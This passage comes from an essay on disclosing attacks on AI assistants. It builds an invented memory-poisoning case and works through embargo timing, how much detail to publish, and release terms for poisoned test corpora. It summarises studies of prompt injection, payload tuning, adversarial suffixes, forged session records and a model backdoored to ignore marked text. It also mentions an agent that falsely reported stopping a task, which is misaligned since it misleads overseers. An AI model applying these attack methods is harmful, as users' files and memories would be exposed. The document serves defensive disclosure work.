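These examples are a good reason to allow more than 30 days for a general weakness, but not to leave the date open. A standards body can announce when a new specification takes effect, but no comparable body decides how assistants handle documents and memory, so a finder who waits for an industry-wide solution may wait for years. Leaving the decision to vendors can also delay publication. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timetable, and the company usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, although it allows exceptions when a vendor is unresponsive or unlikely to act. If a finder needed consent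 from seven developers, the slowest could delay a warning about all the others.

### A model of the choice

A simple model can show how these considerations fit together. The model and its figures are invented for illustration, like the running case, and no study has tested them. It starts with the share of users who are still exposed t weeks after the finder notifies the vendors:

u(t) = f + (1 − f)e^(−rt)

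f is the share that vendors can't or won't protect, and r is the weekly rate at which they protect the rest. u starts at 1, when everyone is exposed, and falls towards f as repairs continue, but never below it.

If the finder publishes after T weeks, the total harm is

H(T) = a × (integral of u(t) from 0 to T) + B × u(T)

The integral adds up the exposure during the embargo. Here a is the harm per week while the attack is secret and B is the harm caused by publication, both calculated as if everyone were exposed. Waiting gives attackers who already know about the weakness more weeks to do harm, but fewer people are exposed when everyone else learns about it.

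To find the best date, take the derivative of H, which is the rate at which total harm changes as T increases:

H′(T) = a × u(T) + B × u′(T) = af − (1 − f)(Br − a)e^(−rT)

If Br is no larger than a, this is never negative, so waiting can't reduce the harm and the finder should publish immediately. If Br is larger, harm falls at first whenever the second term is bigger than af. It reaches its minimum when the two are equal:

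T* = (1/r) ln[(1 − f)(Br − a)/(af)]

If this formula gives a negative number, the best time is again zero.

Suppose a = 1, B = 40 and r = 0.25. Publishing while everyone is exposed then does as much harm as 40 weeks of secrecy with no repairs, and vendors protect about 22% of the remaining fixable users each week. Publishing on the first day gives a total harm of 40 in every row of this table.

| Share that stays exposed (f) | Best time to publish | Harm at best time | Harm at 30 days | Harm at 90 days |
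|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.6 weeks | 7.0 | 17.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 weeks | 28.4 | 30.3 | 29.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 weeks | 40.0 | 41.5 | 48.1 |

The less vendors can fix, the shorter the embargo should be, because more time only helps if somebody can use it to protect users. When f is 0.9, waiting longer than the first few weeks gains little. When f is 0.5, the exact date hardly matters, since publishing after 30 or 90 days does at most 7% more harm than publishing at the best time.

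The model also applies to two points in the debate over software deadlines, rediscovery and severity. If rediscovery doubles the weekly harm during secrecy, so that a = 2, the best time to publish for f = 0.5 falls from 8.8 weeks to 5.5. If a more severe flaw does twice as much damage both before and after publication, a and B both double and T* doesn't change. This gives some support to Project Zero's decision to ignore severity when it sets dates. Anthropic's shorter deadline for severe flaws makes more sense if vendors respond to it by working faster, an effect the model doesn't include.

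#### What the model leaves out

The formula's most important omission is the effect of deadlines on r. Project Zero reported that one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period in which the team used deadlines. If r rises by 40%, to 0.35, the best time for f = 0.5 falls to 7.3 weeks. A deadline that vendors consider impossible could lower r instead. If r fell to 0.05, the formula would give a best time of zero, even though a more realistic deadline might have persuaded the vendors to start work.

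The inputs are also guesses, and B is the hardest to estimate. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes Google research in which attackers were seen using only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. But they exploited one that an AI agent had found within four days of its publication. An average like this is a poor guide to a particular attack. In the example with f = 0.5, raising B from 40 to 400 moves the best time to 18.4 weeks, and lowering B to 4 moves the best time to zero.

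The value of f is hard to agree on even after the event. McDonald and Bar Or name four hosts that deployed defences, of the 11 in their results. If the other seven never act and each host counts equally, f is about 0.64. Two of the four fixes came after roughly two months, which suggests r is about 0.08. With a = 1 and B = 40, the best time to publish is after about three weeks. But OpenAI and Microsoft probably have far more users than most of the other hosts. If the hosts that did nothing had only a fifth of the users, f would be 0.2 and the best time would be after about 27 weeks. Both estimates of f are defensible, and McDonald and Bar Or's five months falls between the two results.

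The model also combines everything that happens after publication into B. Vendors may speed up their repairs once their customers know about the problem, companies that read the warning can restrict their own knowledge bases, and other developers may learn to avoid the same mistake. The model has no separate terms for these benefits, so if f is zero and Br is larger than a, harm keeps falling as the embargo gets longer and there is no best date to publish. This implies that a weakness with a complete fix should stay secret forever, which no sensible finder would accept.

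B also depends on what the finder publishes. Project Zero has argued that its reports on unfixed flaws give attackers little immediate help, because each usually describes one part of an attack that would take substantial work to complete. That argument doesn't apply to a malicious document that anybody can copy. A general warning without a payload has a much smaller B, so it may be best to publish it immediately. The finder can therefore set different dates for the warning and the details.

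Willis (2025) describes a Project Zero trial in which the team announced, about a week after each report, which vendor and product it concerned and when the deadline would expire, but kept the technical details private. For a general weakness, it is better to leave out the products. Attackers learn little from hearing that a complex program has an unspecified flaw, but they could use a list of the seven assistants to see where a published technique is likely to work.

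### Dates for the invented case

Suppose the research team sends all its reports on 1 March 2027. A reasonable timetable would be:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Send the reports and state both publication dates |
| 8 March | Publish a general warning about planted documents and saved memories, without naming products |
| 16 March | Ask CERT/CC for help with the confirmation step if its developer hasn't replied |
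| 31 March | Publish the missing confirmation step |
| 30 April | Publish the results on false instructions |

The 30-day deadline for the confirmation step follows Anthropic's deadline for serious flaws, because the defect could let confidential files leave the company. If the developer is close to a fix on 31 March, the team can allow another 14 days, as Anthropic may do when a maintainer is making progress. The advisory should describe how the assistant sends files without asking, but leave out the memory attack. The team can demonstrate the defect without false memories, and it shouldn't reveal part of the memory finding while seven developers are still working on it.

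Those developers get 60 days because they have more to do. Each has to change its saving rule, test that the assistant still remembers useful things, and look for false entries in existing memories. CERT/CC may also need time to find other affected products. The model gives a similar figure for f = 0.5, but this is weak support because nobody knows the true value of f. A stronger reason is that 60 days allows time for this work without leaving the companies that use the assistants uninformed for most of a year.

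All seven developers should have the same date, and silence from one shouldn't change it. Project Zero used to publish a flaw's details when the vendor refused to fix it, but the team shouldn't do this after a single refusal, because the details could help attackers use the same technique on the other six assistants. If all seven have acted or refused before 30 April, the team has no reason to wait longer. Evidence of real attacks is a reason to move much faster. Anthropic's target in that situation is seven days, and the team should aim to give companies specific protective advice in the same time. The 600 test documents need a separate decision.

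The two dates also affect each other. If the confirmation step is still missing on 30 April, the team's results will show attackers how to plant an instruction in an assistant that sends files without asking. The first report to that developer should explain this and suggest temporarily disabling the assistant's ability to send files if the confirmation step isn't ready in time.

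## Choosing how much of the attack to describe

The research team in the invented case has chosen its publication dates but still has to decide what to publish on each date. It could publish anything from a short warning to the malicious document itself, which would let other researchers check the results.

### Levels of detail

The table lists seven kinds of detail, roughly in order of increasing usefulness to attackers. An optimisation procedure is a method, usually automated, for rewording a payload until it works better. Product names come last because a finder can combine them with any of the other kinds.

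| Detail | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | What readers can't check without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the weakness | A reason to review documents and saved memories | Very little if similar attacks are public | Whether there is a problem |
| Mechanism | The stages where they can block the attack | A plan that still needs working text | Whether their own product might be exposed |
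| Success rates | A way to rank the risk and compare defences | A guide to where effort pays off | How serious and reliable the attack is |
| Sanitised example | A pattern to look for in documents and logs | A model to imitate | Whether the document would look ordinary to a person |
| Exact payload | A direct test of their own product | An attack that is ready to use | Whether the reported rates are right |
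| Optimisation procedure | New attacks for testing each new defence | New payloads when vendors block the old ones | Whether the payload was typical or the best of thousands |
| Names of affected products | A warning to the right customers | A list of targets | Whether the weakness is general |

Success rates are misleading without the test conditions. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) showed an agent one malicious instruction and checked whether the agent carried it out in any later session. With the memory system Letta and a payload tuned for it, the agent did so in 50.5% of runs when it started with an empty memory and did one kind of work. It never did so when its memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and its work was more varied. Someone who saw only the first result could badly overestimate the risk to a long-standing user.

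Sanitised examples are also easy to get wrong. The text of a memory attack has to persuade the assistant to save an instruction that the attacker wants it to follow later. If the finder replaces the attacker's email address with a dummy, the example looks harmless, but it still contains the persuasive wording, which is the hard part to write. Anyone can put a real address back in. It is safer to paraphrase that wording, for example by saying that the text resembled an office procedure.

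Published work varies widely in how much it reveals. Leong released the malicious document, the harmless documents around it and the prompts, so that others could reproduce the experiments exactly. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact jailbreak prompts and the descriptions of two harmful requests, but offered the full material to researchers who asked. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026), a study of attacks through agents' add-on skills, removes sensitive payloads from its public version.

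*ToxicRAG* (2026), a study of poisoned document collections, withholds any procedure for gaining write access to real systems and any tool for inserting documents into them automatically. This precaution is sensible because a poisoned document is useless to an attacker who can't get it into the knowledge base.

### The argument for openness

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) sets out the computer security community's case against secrecy. That case goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a system's design can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because it creates a false sense of security and keeps out people who might find the flaws.

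They apply the same reasoning to papers that describe attacks. The vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the particular attack a researcher found, so keeping the attack secret leaves the flaw for someone else to exploit. Like Rauch, they also value publication because it teaches other designers what to avoid.

Their best example of a general weakness is anonymised data. Organisations used to remove the names from census records or film-viewing histories and publish the rest. Experts had long doubted that this was safe, but organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers re-identified people in published data. Nobody found a perfect method of anonymisation, but the attacks appear to have made organisations more cautious about publishing such data. This suggests that a demonstration can be useful even when the idea is already public and there is no complete fix.

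Hall and colleagues describe a broad preference for disclosure in stages rather than all at once, and they expect an attack paper to offer mitigations or some other insight beyond the attack. They also acknowledge that it may be harder to identify who is affected by a flaw in an AI system.

### When fixes are slow or incomplete

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers borrowed the case for openness from computer security, where openness works unusually well. A software patch is often quick to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users over the internet. When these conditions don't hold, publication may help attackers more than defenders.

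In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing physical locks in buildings around the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, although publishing such flaws was normal in his field, computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. For defenders, the main questions are whether a good solution exists and how hard it is to spread. They tentatively conclude that publication would make security worse in a significant share of AI cases. Their analysis leaves out the other benefits of open research, so it isn't a general case for secrecy.

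Most of their AI examples involve people using AI to deceive others, such as criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. No one can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Memory poisoning is easier to defend against, because it attacks software that developers can change. But the available fixes are only partial, so they aren't fully comparable to ordinary patches.

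The two arguments are most useful when applied to different levels of detail. A company that uses an assistant needs to know an attack's mechanism to take the precautions described earlier, but it doesn't need the exact text. The case for openness about an attack's existence and mechanism is therefore strong.

Exact payloads are different because an attacker may be able to use one against several products. Retrieval tests by Chang and colleagues showed that payloads vary in how well they transfer, but in the invented case one document worked on seven assistants. The team can send that document to the developers privately, so publishing it would mainly help attackers, along with defenders the team hasn't reached. Shevlane and Dafoe's concern is more persuasive here, though withholding the payload would make it harder for a company that built its own assistant to test for the weakness.

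### The test of marginal help

Researchers often defend a detailed publication by saying that the attack is already public. To test this argument, a finder can estimate the publication's marginal help, meaning how much easier it makes an attack than already available material does. The idea comes from debates about releasing AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines the marginal risk of an open release as the risk it adds compared with existing alternatives.

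*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) summarises a six-step framework that Kapoor and colleagues developed for open models. A finder could adapt it to an attack paper as follows:

1. Identify who might use the attack, and against whom.
2. Estimate the risk from methods that are already public.
3. List the existing defences against those methods.
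4. Measure what the new material adds, including any saving in skill or time.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The fourth step is about more than novelty. For each group of possible attackers, a rough measure is

extra attackers = N × (p₁ − p₀)

Here N is the number of people in the group, p₀ is the chance that one of them can build a working attack from public material, and p₁ is the chance after the new publication. Suppose there are 10 experts and 1,000 people who could copy an attack but not write one. If a description of the mechanism raises each expert's chance from 80% to 90% and each copier's from zero to 0.1%, it adds about two attackers. If the exact payload instead raises each expert's chance to 95% and each copier's to 20%, it adds about 200. These figures are invented to illustrate why a payload can do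 a lot of harm even when it is based on an old idea.

People outside the security field already use memory poisoning. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicked the button, the prompt instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Freely available tools helped the companies create these buttons. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) argues that attackers could plausibly develop similar methods on their own, and Microsoft's finding supports this for simple versions. Keeping the basic idea secret would therefore protect few people, but a better tool could still make such attacks more effective.

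#### What tuning adds

Yang and colleagues measured how much the wording matters. They started with ordinary malicious instructions and had a language model revise them over several rounds, using feedback from test runs. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction in at least one later session.

| Memory system | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
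| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Earlier papers had already made the idea behind both columns public, but not the tuned payload. An attacker who wanted a 90% chance of at least one success against Mem0 would need about 15 independent attempts with the ordinary payload and five with the tuned one.

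The tuned payloads also worked with three language models that Yang and colleagues hadn't used for tuning. Their main results for those models cover only tuned payloads, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from tuning. They also tuned separately for each memory system, which means the results don't show that a payload made for Mem0 would work on Letta.

#### The 2023 suffix release

The same distinction applies to an influential earlier paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It described an automatic way to produce suffixes, strings added to a harmful request so that a model answers it. Some suffixes also worked on models they weren't made for. The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, then published the method and the code.

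Zou and colleagues justified full release by arguing that similar techniques were already in print, that a determined team could discover the method, and that the additional harm would be small. The components were already in print, but the researchers also reported that combining them carefully made the attack much more reliable. On one test, their method succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 25% for an earlier method. Publishing the code meant that other people didn't have to work out the combination themselves.

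The claim that releasing the attack would do little additional harm was more reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, which mostly produced text and already had many published jailbreaks. It would be harder to defend for an agent that can send a company's files. Researchers were still publishing related attacks two years later, including *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025). The release therefore didn't end the problem quickly, but this doesn't show whether it helped attackers or defenders more.

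#### Choosing a baseline

The result of the marginal-help test depends on what the finder compares the publication with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines marginal risk as a difference from a chosen baseline and criticises the term's inconsistent use. The *International AI Safety Report* warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases add up to a large one. If ten papers each made an attack 10% easier than the previous paper did, none would seem to add much, but together they would make it about 2.6 times as easy.

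Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore what others have published or are expected to publish, and ask what choice they would like the whole field to make. This is a good answer to someone who publishes a payload because a competitor might do so next month. It goes too far for material that anyone can already download, because withholding another copy protects nobody. A reasonable compromise is to compare the new material with both the latest paper and what was public at some fixed earlier date.

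A finder can often measure the difference by running the best public payload on the same products. Such comparisons seem to be rare. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations of open models still don't systematically compare the models with existing tools.

### *Ring-0 by Default*

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) shows how researchers can name products and still withhold working attacks. The paper compares AI agents with operating systems, which control what other programs can do on a computer. "Ring 0" is the most privileged level at which software can run. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and judged that agents lacked 65 of them, mostly protections. They then ran 13 experiments on the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google).

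They describe each gap as a missing or weak mechanism, such as no limit on how many layers of helper programs an agent can start. They leave out working injection strings and step-by-step instructions. They also chose not to look for inputs that would make an automated permission checker approve a dangerous action, so they had no such payload to withhold.

Readers lose little from these omissions, because Li and colleagues were testing whether protections exist, not how often attacks succeed. In one experiment, they added a forged record to a saved session. When the session resumed, each of the three agents passed the record to the model as a user message in all eight of its runs. The record's text was harmless, but it showed as clearly as a hostile instruction would have that the agents didn't check where the record came from.

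Li and colleagues name the products to show that missing protections are the norm and not one vendor's oversight. Readers couldn't evaluate that claim if the products were anonymized. The paper also gives the product version for each result and reports where products did well. For example, Codex CLI stopped a background task correctly, while Claude Code said it had stopped one that was still running.

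They say they have notified vendors of the product-specific behaviours, although they consider none of them an exploit because each requires write access to the user's files. This is somewhat too reassuring, because in the same experiments Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session records in their most permissive mode. An attacker who controlled one of these agents through a planted document might therefore not need separate access to the files, so they were right to tell the vendors.

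Li and colleagues also plan to release the code for all 13 experiments. Someone with that code could presumably replace the harmless text in the forged record with a hostile instruction. Leaving out the injection strings still makes misuse harder, but a finder should check what the released code already does before relying on such omissions.

### The level of detail for the invented case

The research team can follow much of this approach, but it also claims that its attack worked on seven assistants out of ten, and readers can't fully check that without the payload. A reasonable choice for the results on false instructions would be:

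| Detail | Decision |
|---|---|
| Existence | Publish in the general warning on 8 March |
| Mechanism | Outline it on 8 March with protective advice, and explain it fully on 30 April |
| Success rates | Publish on 30 April with the test conditions and number of runs |
| Sanitised example | Paraphrase the planted document on 30 April |
| Exact payload | Give it to the affected developers, but don't publish it |
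| Optimisation procedure | Say how many versions the team tried, but withhold any code that improves them |
| Product names | Name all ten assistants and their versions on 30 April |

The hardest choice is whether to name the assistants that failed. The email-agent paper discussed earlier withheld CVE identifiers to avoid pointing attackers to unfixed flaws, and the same concern applies here. But if the team named the ten assistants without saying which seven had failed, an attacker who picked one at random would still have a 70% chance of choosing a vulnerable one, and customers wouldn't know whether to check their saved memories. By 30 April the developers will have had 60 days to respond, so warning customers matters more than the small protection from hiding the results.

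The assistant that sends data without asking may need an exception. If its developer still hasn't added a confirmation step by 30 April, the team should withhold that assistant's memory result, report six failures out of nine, and state that the results are incomplete. The team should add the tenth result when the repair is ready. The separate advisory about the missing confirmation step can include full steps to reproduce the defect, because the test is an ordinary request to send a harmless file.

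The team can make up for some of what it withholds. It can publish its test logs with the payload removed and ask an outside researcher to repeat the test and report the result. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code calculated from its exact contents. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later receives the document can confirm it is the one the team tested.

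Before its final decision on the payload, the team should test Leong's released document on the same ten assistants. If that document works on six or seven of them, the team's version adds little, so there is less reason to withhold it. If it works on only one, most of the extra success probably comes from the team's wording, which the team should keep private.

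## Setting release conditions for benchmarks and poisoned corpora

The research team in the invented case has decided not to publish the document that worked on seven assistants, but it still has to decide what to do with its 600 test documents. Developers could use them to check that a repair stops more than one document, and researchers could use them to compare defences on the same material. The usual compromise is controlled access, which means releasing material only to approved people under stated terms. The right terms depend on what the team wants to prevent.

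### Misuse and contamination

One danger is misuse, since an attacker could copy the payloads. The other is contamination, which occurs when test items end up in a model's training data and make its test score unreliable. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare it to an exam in which two students both score 92%, but one had seen the answers. Contamination with poisoned documents would make an assistant look safer than it is. A model trained on all 600 poisoned documents might learn to ignore them but still save a false instruction from a new one.

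In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on software with vulnerabilities, including some that they had reported privately and nobody had patched yet. They withheld the code, the exploit instructions, the patches and the agents' logs because this material could help attackers, and because future models could learn the solutions in training or look them up during a test. They published anonymised results and the analysis scripts, and they invite researchers to apply for access to the rest. Outsiders can therefore recompute the tables, but they need permission to rerun the tests.

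These two reasons for secrecy expire at different times. Once users have installed a patch, an exploit for the old version is little use to attackers, but publishing it would still spoil a test that researchers want to reuse. Once researchers retire a test, contamination no longer matters, but the test's payloads may still work on real products.

The reasons for restricting release also conflict over who should get the material. To prevent misuse, the team should give the payloads to developers and withhold them from strangers, but to prevent contamination it should be most careful with developers, because they train the models and tune the filters. A developer that adds the payloads to its training data may protect its users but also invalidate the test.

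| Material | Risk of misuse | Risk of contamination | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working payloads | High | High | Share some for repairs and hold others back |
| Labels that identify the malicious documents | Low | High | Keep private while the test is in use |
| Scoring code | Low | Fairly low | Publish |
| Payloads from a retired test | High if products are still vulnerable | None | Restrict until the risk falls |

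### What a private test set can't prevent

Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types and argue that keeping the test items private prevents only direct contamination:

- **Direct:** the model trained on the items themselves, perhaps reworded or translated. In one case they cite, training on reworded questions raised a fairly small model's score to the level of GPT-4.
- **Derivative:** the model trained on the sources from which someone wrote the items. This would apply if the team had adapted its documents from published attacks.
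- **Temporal:** the model trained on later events that reveal the answer. This matters for forecasting questions and hardly at all for poisoned documents.
- **Distributional:** the items are new, but they follow a pattern that the model knows well.
- **Acquired:** the system finds the answers during the test, for example by searching the web.

Distributional contamination is a serious problem for a poisoned corpus, because people usually write large collections from templates. Suppose the team wrote its 600 documents from 30 templates, 20 from each. A developer with one document from each template might learn to block most of the other 570. The team should therefore hold back whole templates rather than individual documents.

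Angulo and colleagues recommend detecting this type by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as names and numbers, and reporting how much the score changes. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) ran a similar test on a filter that blocks familiar attack phrases. It blocked 4 of 20 jailbreak prompts but only 5 of 100 paraphrases written by a language model. Maiorano checked only a small sample of the paraphrases by hand, so some may have lost their harmful intent. Even so, a developer that had tuned its filter to the original prompts could have reported a much better result than its users would get.

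Acquired contamination depends on the conditions of each run, so nobody can certify in advance that a corpus is free of it. Testers have to record whether the assistant had web access, and they have to check the logs for signs that it found the documents online. Angulo and colleagues offer a disclosure form for these details and accept "unknown" as an answer. Testers should answer "unknown" for any assistant that has already processed the documents on a vendor's servers, unless they know that the vendor kept no copies.

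The five types are more useful as a checklist than as a measure. When two outside readers applied the scheme to 29 documents, their median agreement was only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Poisoned documents on the open web

A poisoned document might affect a live system even if no one intends an attack. If the team posted the corpus on an ordinary web page, a search engine could index it, and an assistant that searches the web could retrieve a document and save its false instruction.

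The document would first have to rank near the top of the search results. This is unlikely for a common question, because many legitimate pages already answer it. It is more likely for a narrow question, such as a request for examples of memory poisoning, so researchers' assistants may face the greatest risk.

A company's internal search is probably a more dangerous route. A security employee might download the corpus to a shared drive that the company's assistant can search. Documents that imitate office procedures would then compete in search results with perhaps a few hundred real ones.

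This argument rests on how retrieval works, and nobody seems to have documented a test corpus poisoning a live system by accident. The nearest evidence is from cases cited by Angulo and colleagues, in which agents searching the web during an evaluation found the benchmark and its answers. Agents can evidently reach published test material, but those agents were trying to solve the benchmark's tasks, which an office worker's assistant wouldn't be doing. The risk justifies simple precautions, such as distributing the corpus only in an encrypted archive that search engines can't read, but it is a weak reason to withhold the corpus entirely.

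### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) explains its release decisions in unusual detail. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and researchers that develops tests for AI systems. The benchmark measures how much more often a model gives harmful answers when known jailbreaks disguise the request. It has 24 requests in each of 11 hazard categories, such as violent crime and indiscriminate weapons, for a total of 264. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones.

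For each release decision, they proposed weighing how severe the weakness is, how well it transfers to other systems, how easily an attacker could use it widely, and how easily it can be patched. They treated every decision as irreversible because nobody can take back published results. They also judged material by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the harm they thought typical.

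This approach led to different plans for two of the most sensitive categories. For indiscriminate weapons, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the systems tested, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and the need for specialised knowledge is a major barrier for attackers. Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. But MLCommons expects to publish results for each system in future, because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

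Judging a release by its worst realistic harm makes sense because publication can't be reversed, whereas a team that withholds a document can still publish it later. But almost any attack has an alarming worst case, and this standard leaves out what defenders lose through secrecy. It works better for identifying material that nobody should publish. For everything else, the previous section's test of marginal help is a better guide.

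| Published | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|
| Overall results for each system | Results for each system by hazard or type of attack |
| Results by hazard and type of attack, pooled across systems | The names of the attacks and the requests paired with each |
| The method for choosing requests | The disguised requests and the code that produces them |
| Scoring rules and the automated judge's error rates | The judge's models, prompts and thresholds |

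MLCommons reserves the withheld material, the models' answers and the human ratings for authorised auditors and researchers. Several of these choices are meant to prevent contamination. A developer who knew exactly how the judge worked could tune a model to score well without making it safer. MLCommons also limited this version to open-weight models, partly to control who kept copies of the prompts. The protection is incomplete because the 264 original requests came from a public practice set. Later versions should draw on a private one.

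Developers had 14 days' notice before publication. They could have declined publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Two weeks may be enough to check a public comparison and prepare a response, but the seven developers in the invented case would need longer because they have to change their products.

#### Why MLCommons withheld the detailed results

A member organisation suggested that MLCommons should not publish results for one system in one hazard category without a margin of error. MLCommons adopted the condition and then found that it couldn't meet it.

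One problem was that each category had only 24 plain requests. A system that gave one unsafe answer would have a rate of 4.2%, but the Wilson interval used earlier would run from 0.7% to 20%. Pooling the eight systems gives 192 answers per category. The lowest pooled rate, for violent crime, was 1.56% (three unsafe answers), with an interval from about 0.5% to 4.5%. That interval is probably still too narrow, because all eight systems answered the same 24 requests.

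Disguising each request in several ways produces more answers, but they aren't independent. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information:

effective number = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of requests, k is the number of disguises for each, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same request. With 24 requests, 11 disguises and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, the 264 answers carry only as much information as 88 independent ones. Likewise, if each of the 30 templates in the team's corpus has 20 documents and the correlation within a template is 0.5, the 600 documents carry about as much information as 57 independent ones.

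The automated judge was a bigger problem. Maple and colleagues compared its decisions with human ratings of 859 answers, most of them rated by one person. The judge passed 16.4% of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as harmful. If the same error rates applied to the benchmark itself, the share of answers flagged would be

flagged share = 0.836t + 0.379(1 − t)

where t is the true share of harmful answers. This can't be lower than 37.9%, even if every answer is safe, but the judge flagged only 18.65% of answers to the disguised requests. Its error rates on the benchmark must therefore have been different, perhaps because the human-rated sample contained more difficult cases. This means that readers can't use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors may vary between systems and hazards, so withholding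 the detailed results was the right decision. It is also a reason to be cautious about the pooled figures they did publish.

#### Applying the criteria to poisoned documents

The benchmark excludes agents and data poisoning, so its rules don't directly cover the 600 documents, and extending them requires an argument. The criteria still support restricting the payloads, because a successful attack could expose private files, one document has already worked on seven assistants, a single planted copy could reach everyone who searches a knowledge base, and no developer has a complete fix.

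The team's case is less severe for two reasons. An attacker needs a way to plant the document, while anyone can type a jailbreak into a chatbot. Developers can also update assistants that run on their own servers, but nobody can patch every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

### What to restrict, and for how long

Other researchers have released some of their material and restricted the rest. One way to decide what to release is to ask who gains most from each part. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, trained models to ignore any text between two special marks. Such a model could review a program and overlook a vulnerability that an attacker had marked. He released the detection tools and the programs that generate the training data, but gives researchers the altered models only after approving each request. He reasoned that the attack is easy to reproduce from the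 basic idea, while detection depends on details that people could easily miss.

This is a convincing reason to publish the detection tools, but a less convincing one to publish the data generators, which also save an attacker some work. A few questions about marked text are enough to identify a leaked model, but an attacker who trained a new model could choose different marks.

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) divides its material into a public set, which contains the scoring rules and edited prompts, and a restricted set, which contains full transcripts for affected vendors and peer reviewers. The published outputs keep the order of the steps but replace details such as file paths with placeholders. The placeholders stop people from running the outputs as they stand, but a skilled attacker could fill them in. The restricted set also gives little help to defenders outside the two approved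 groups, such as a company that built its own assistant.

Restrictions can also end when repairs are ready. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find vulnerabilities in 13 Android apps and revealed 23 that had not been reported before. When the paper appeared, the apps' maintainers had confirmed 12 of these and patched seven. The researchers released the test software with five already public vulnerabilities and will add others as fixes ship. They withheld the agents' exploits and logs. This schedule works because each vulnerability has a maintainer and a fix. A general weakness may never have a complete fix, so its test material needs a review date instead.

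Zhang and colleagues also released 495 automatic checks, an approach that could help limit contamination. Each check looks for a broken security rule rather than a particular attack. For example, one detects whether another app has changed the phone's recorded location. A developer who reads it learns what counts as a successful attack, but not how to carry one out. The team could similarly publish code that checks whether an assistant saved an instruction from a document or sent a file without asking.

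Some material needs no restriction. Maiorano published all 17 test prompts in a study based on a list of major risks to language-model software from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. Most of the targets were small simulated programs with no real users, and the prompts used familiar techniques, so publication gave attackers very little. However, results from simulated targets provide little information about real products. The study also leaves out OWASP's categories for poisoning and for weaknesses in retrieval, so it is a useful precedent for releasing a small practice set but not the team's corpus.

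### What a hash commitment can prove

The cryptographic hash suggested earlier for one document can also cover a whole collection. Publishing the hash is called a hash commitment, because the team can't change the documents afterwards without being detected. Schwarz offers a hash commitment to reviewers and affected vendors. Maiorano recorded a hash of the test prompts before the first run so that any later changes would show.

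For the 600 documents, the team could make a commitment in three steps:

1. Attach a different random string to each document and calculate a hash of the two together: hᵢ = H(rᵢ, dᵢ). Here dᵢ is the document, rᵢ is the random string and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 256-bit number.
2. Combine all the hashes into one: C = H(h₁, h₂, …, h₆₀₀). Publish C through a service that independently records the date.
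3. To reveal one document, hand over its text, its random string and the list of 600 hashes. The recipient recalculates that document's hash and then C.

Changing a single character would change C, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different document with the same SHA-256 hash. Because the documents follow templates, without the random strings someone who knew a template could try different wordings until one matched a published hash.

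Committing to each document separately also makes spot checks possible. If 30 of the 600 documents don't match the team's description, an auditor who examines 60 chosen at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one mismatch.

However, a commitment can't prove any of the following:

- **The test results.** The team could commit to one set of documents and test another, or misreport what happened.
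- **A fair selection.** The team could commit to several collections and reveal only the one with the most impressive results.
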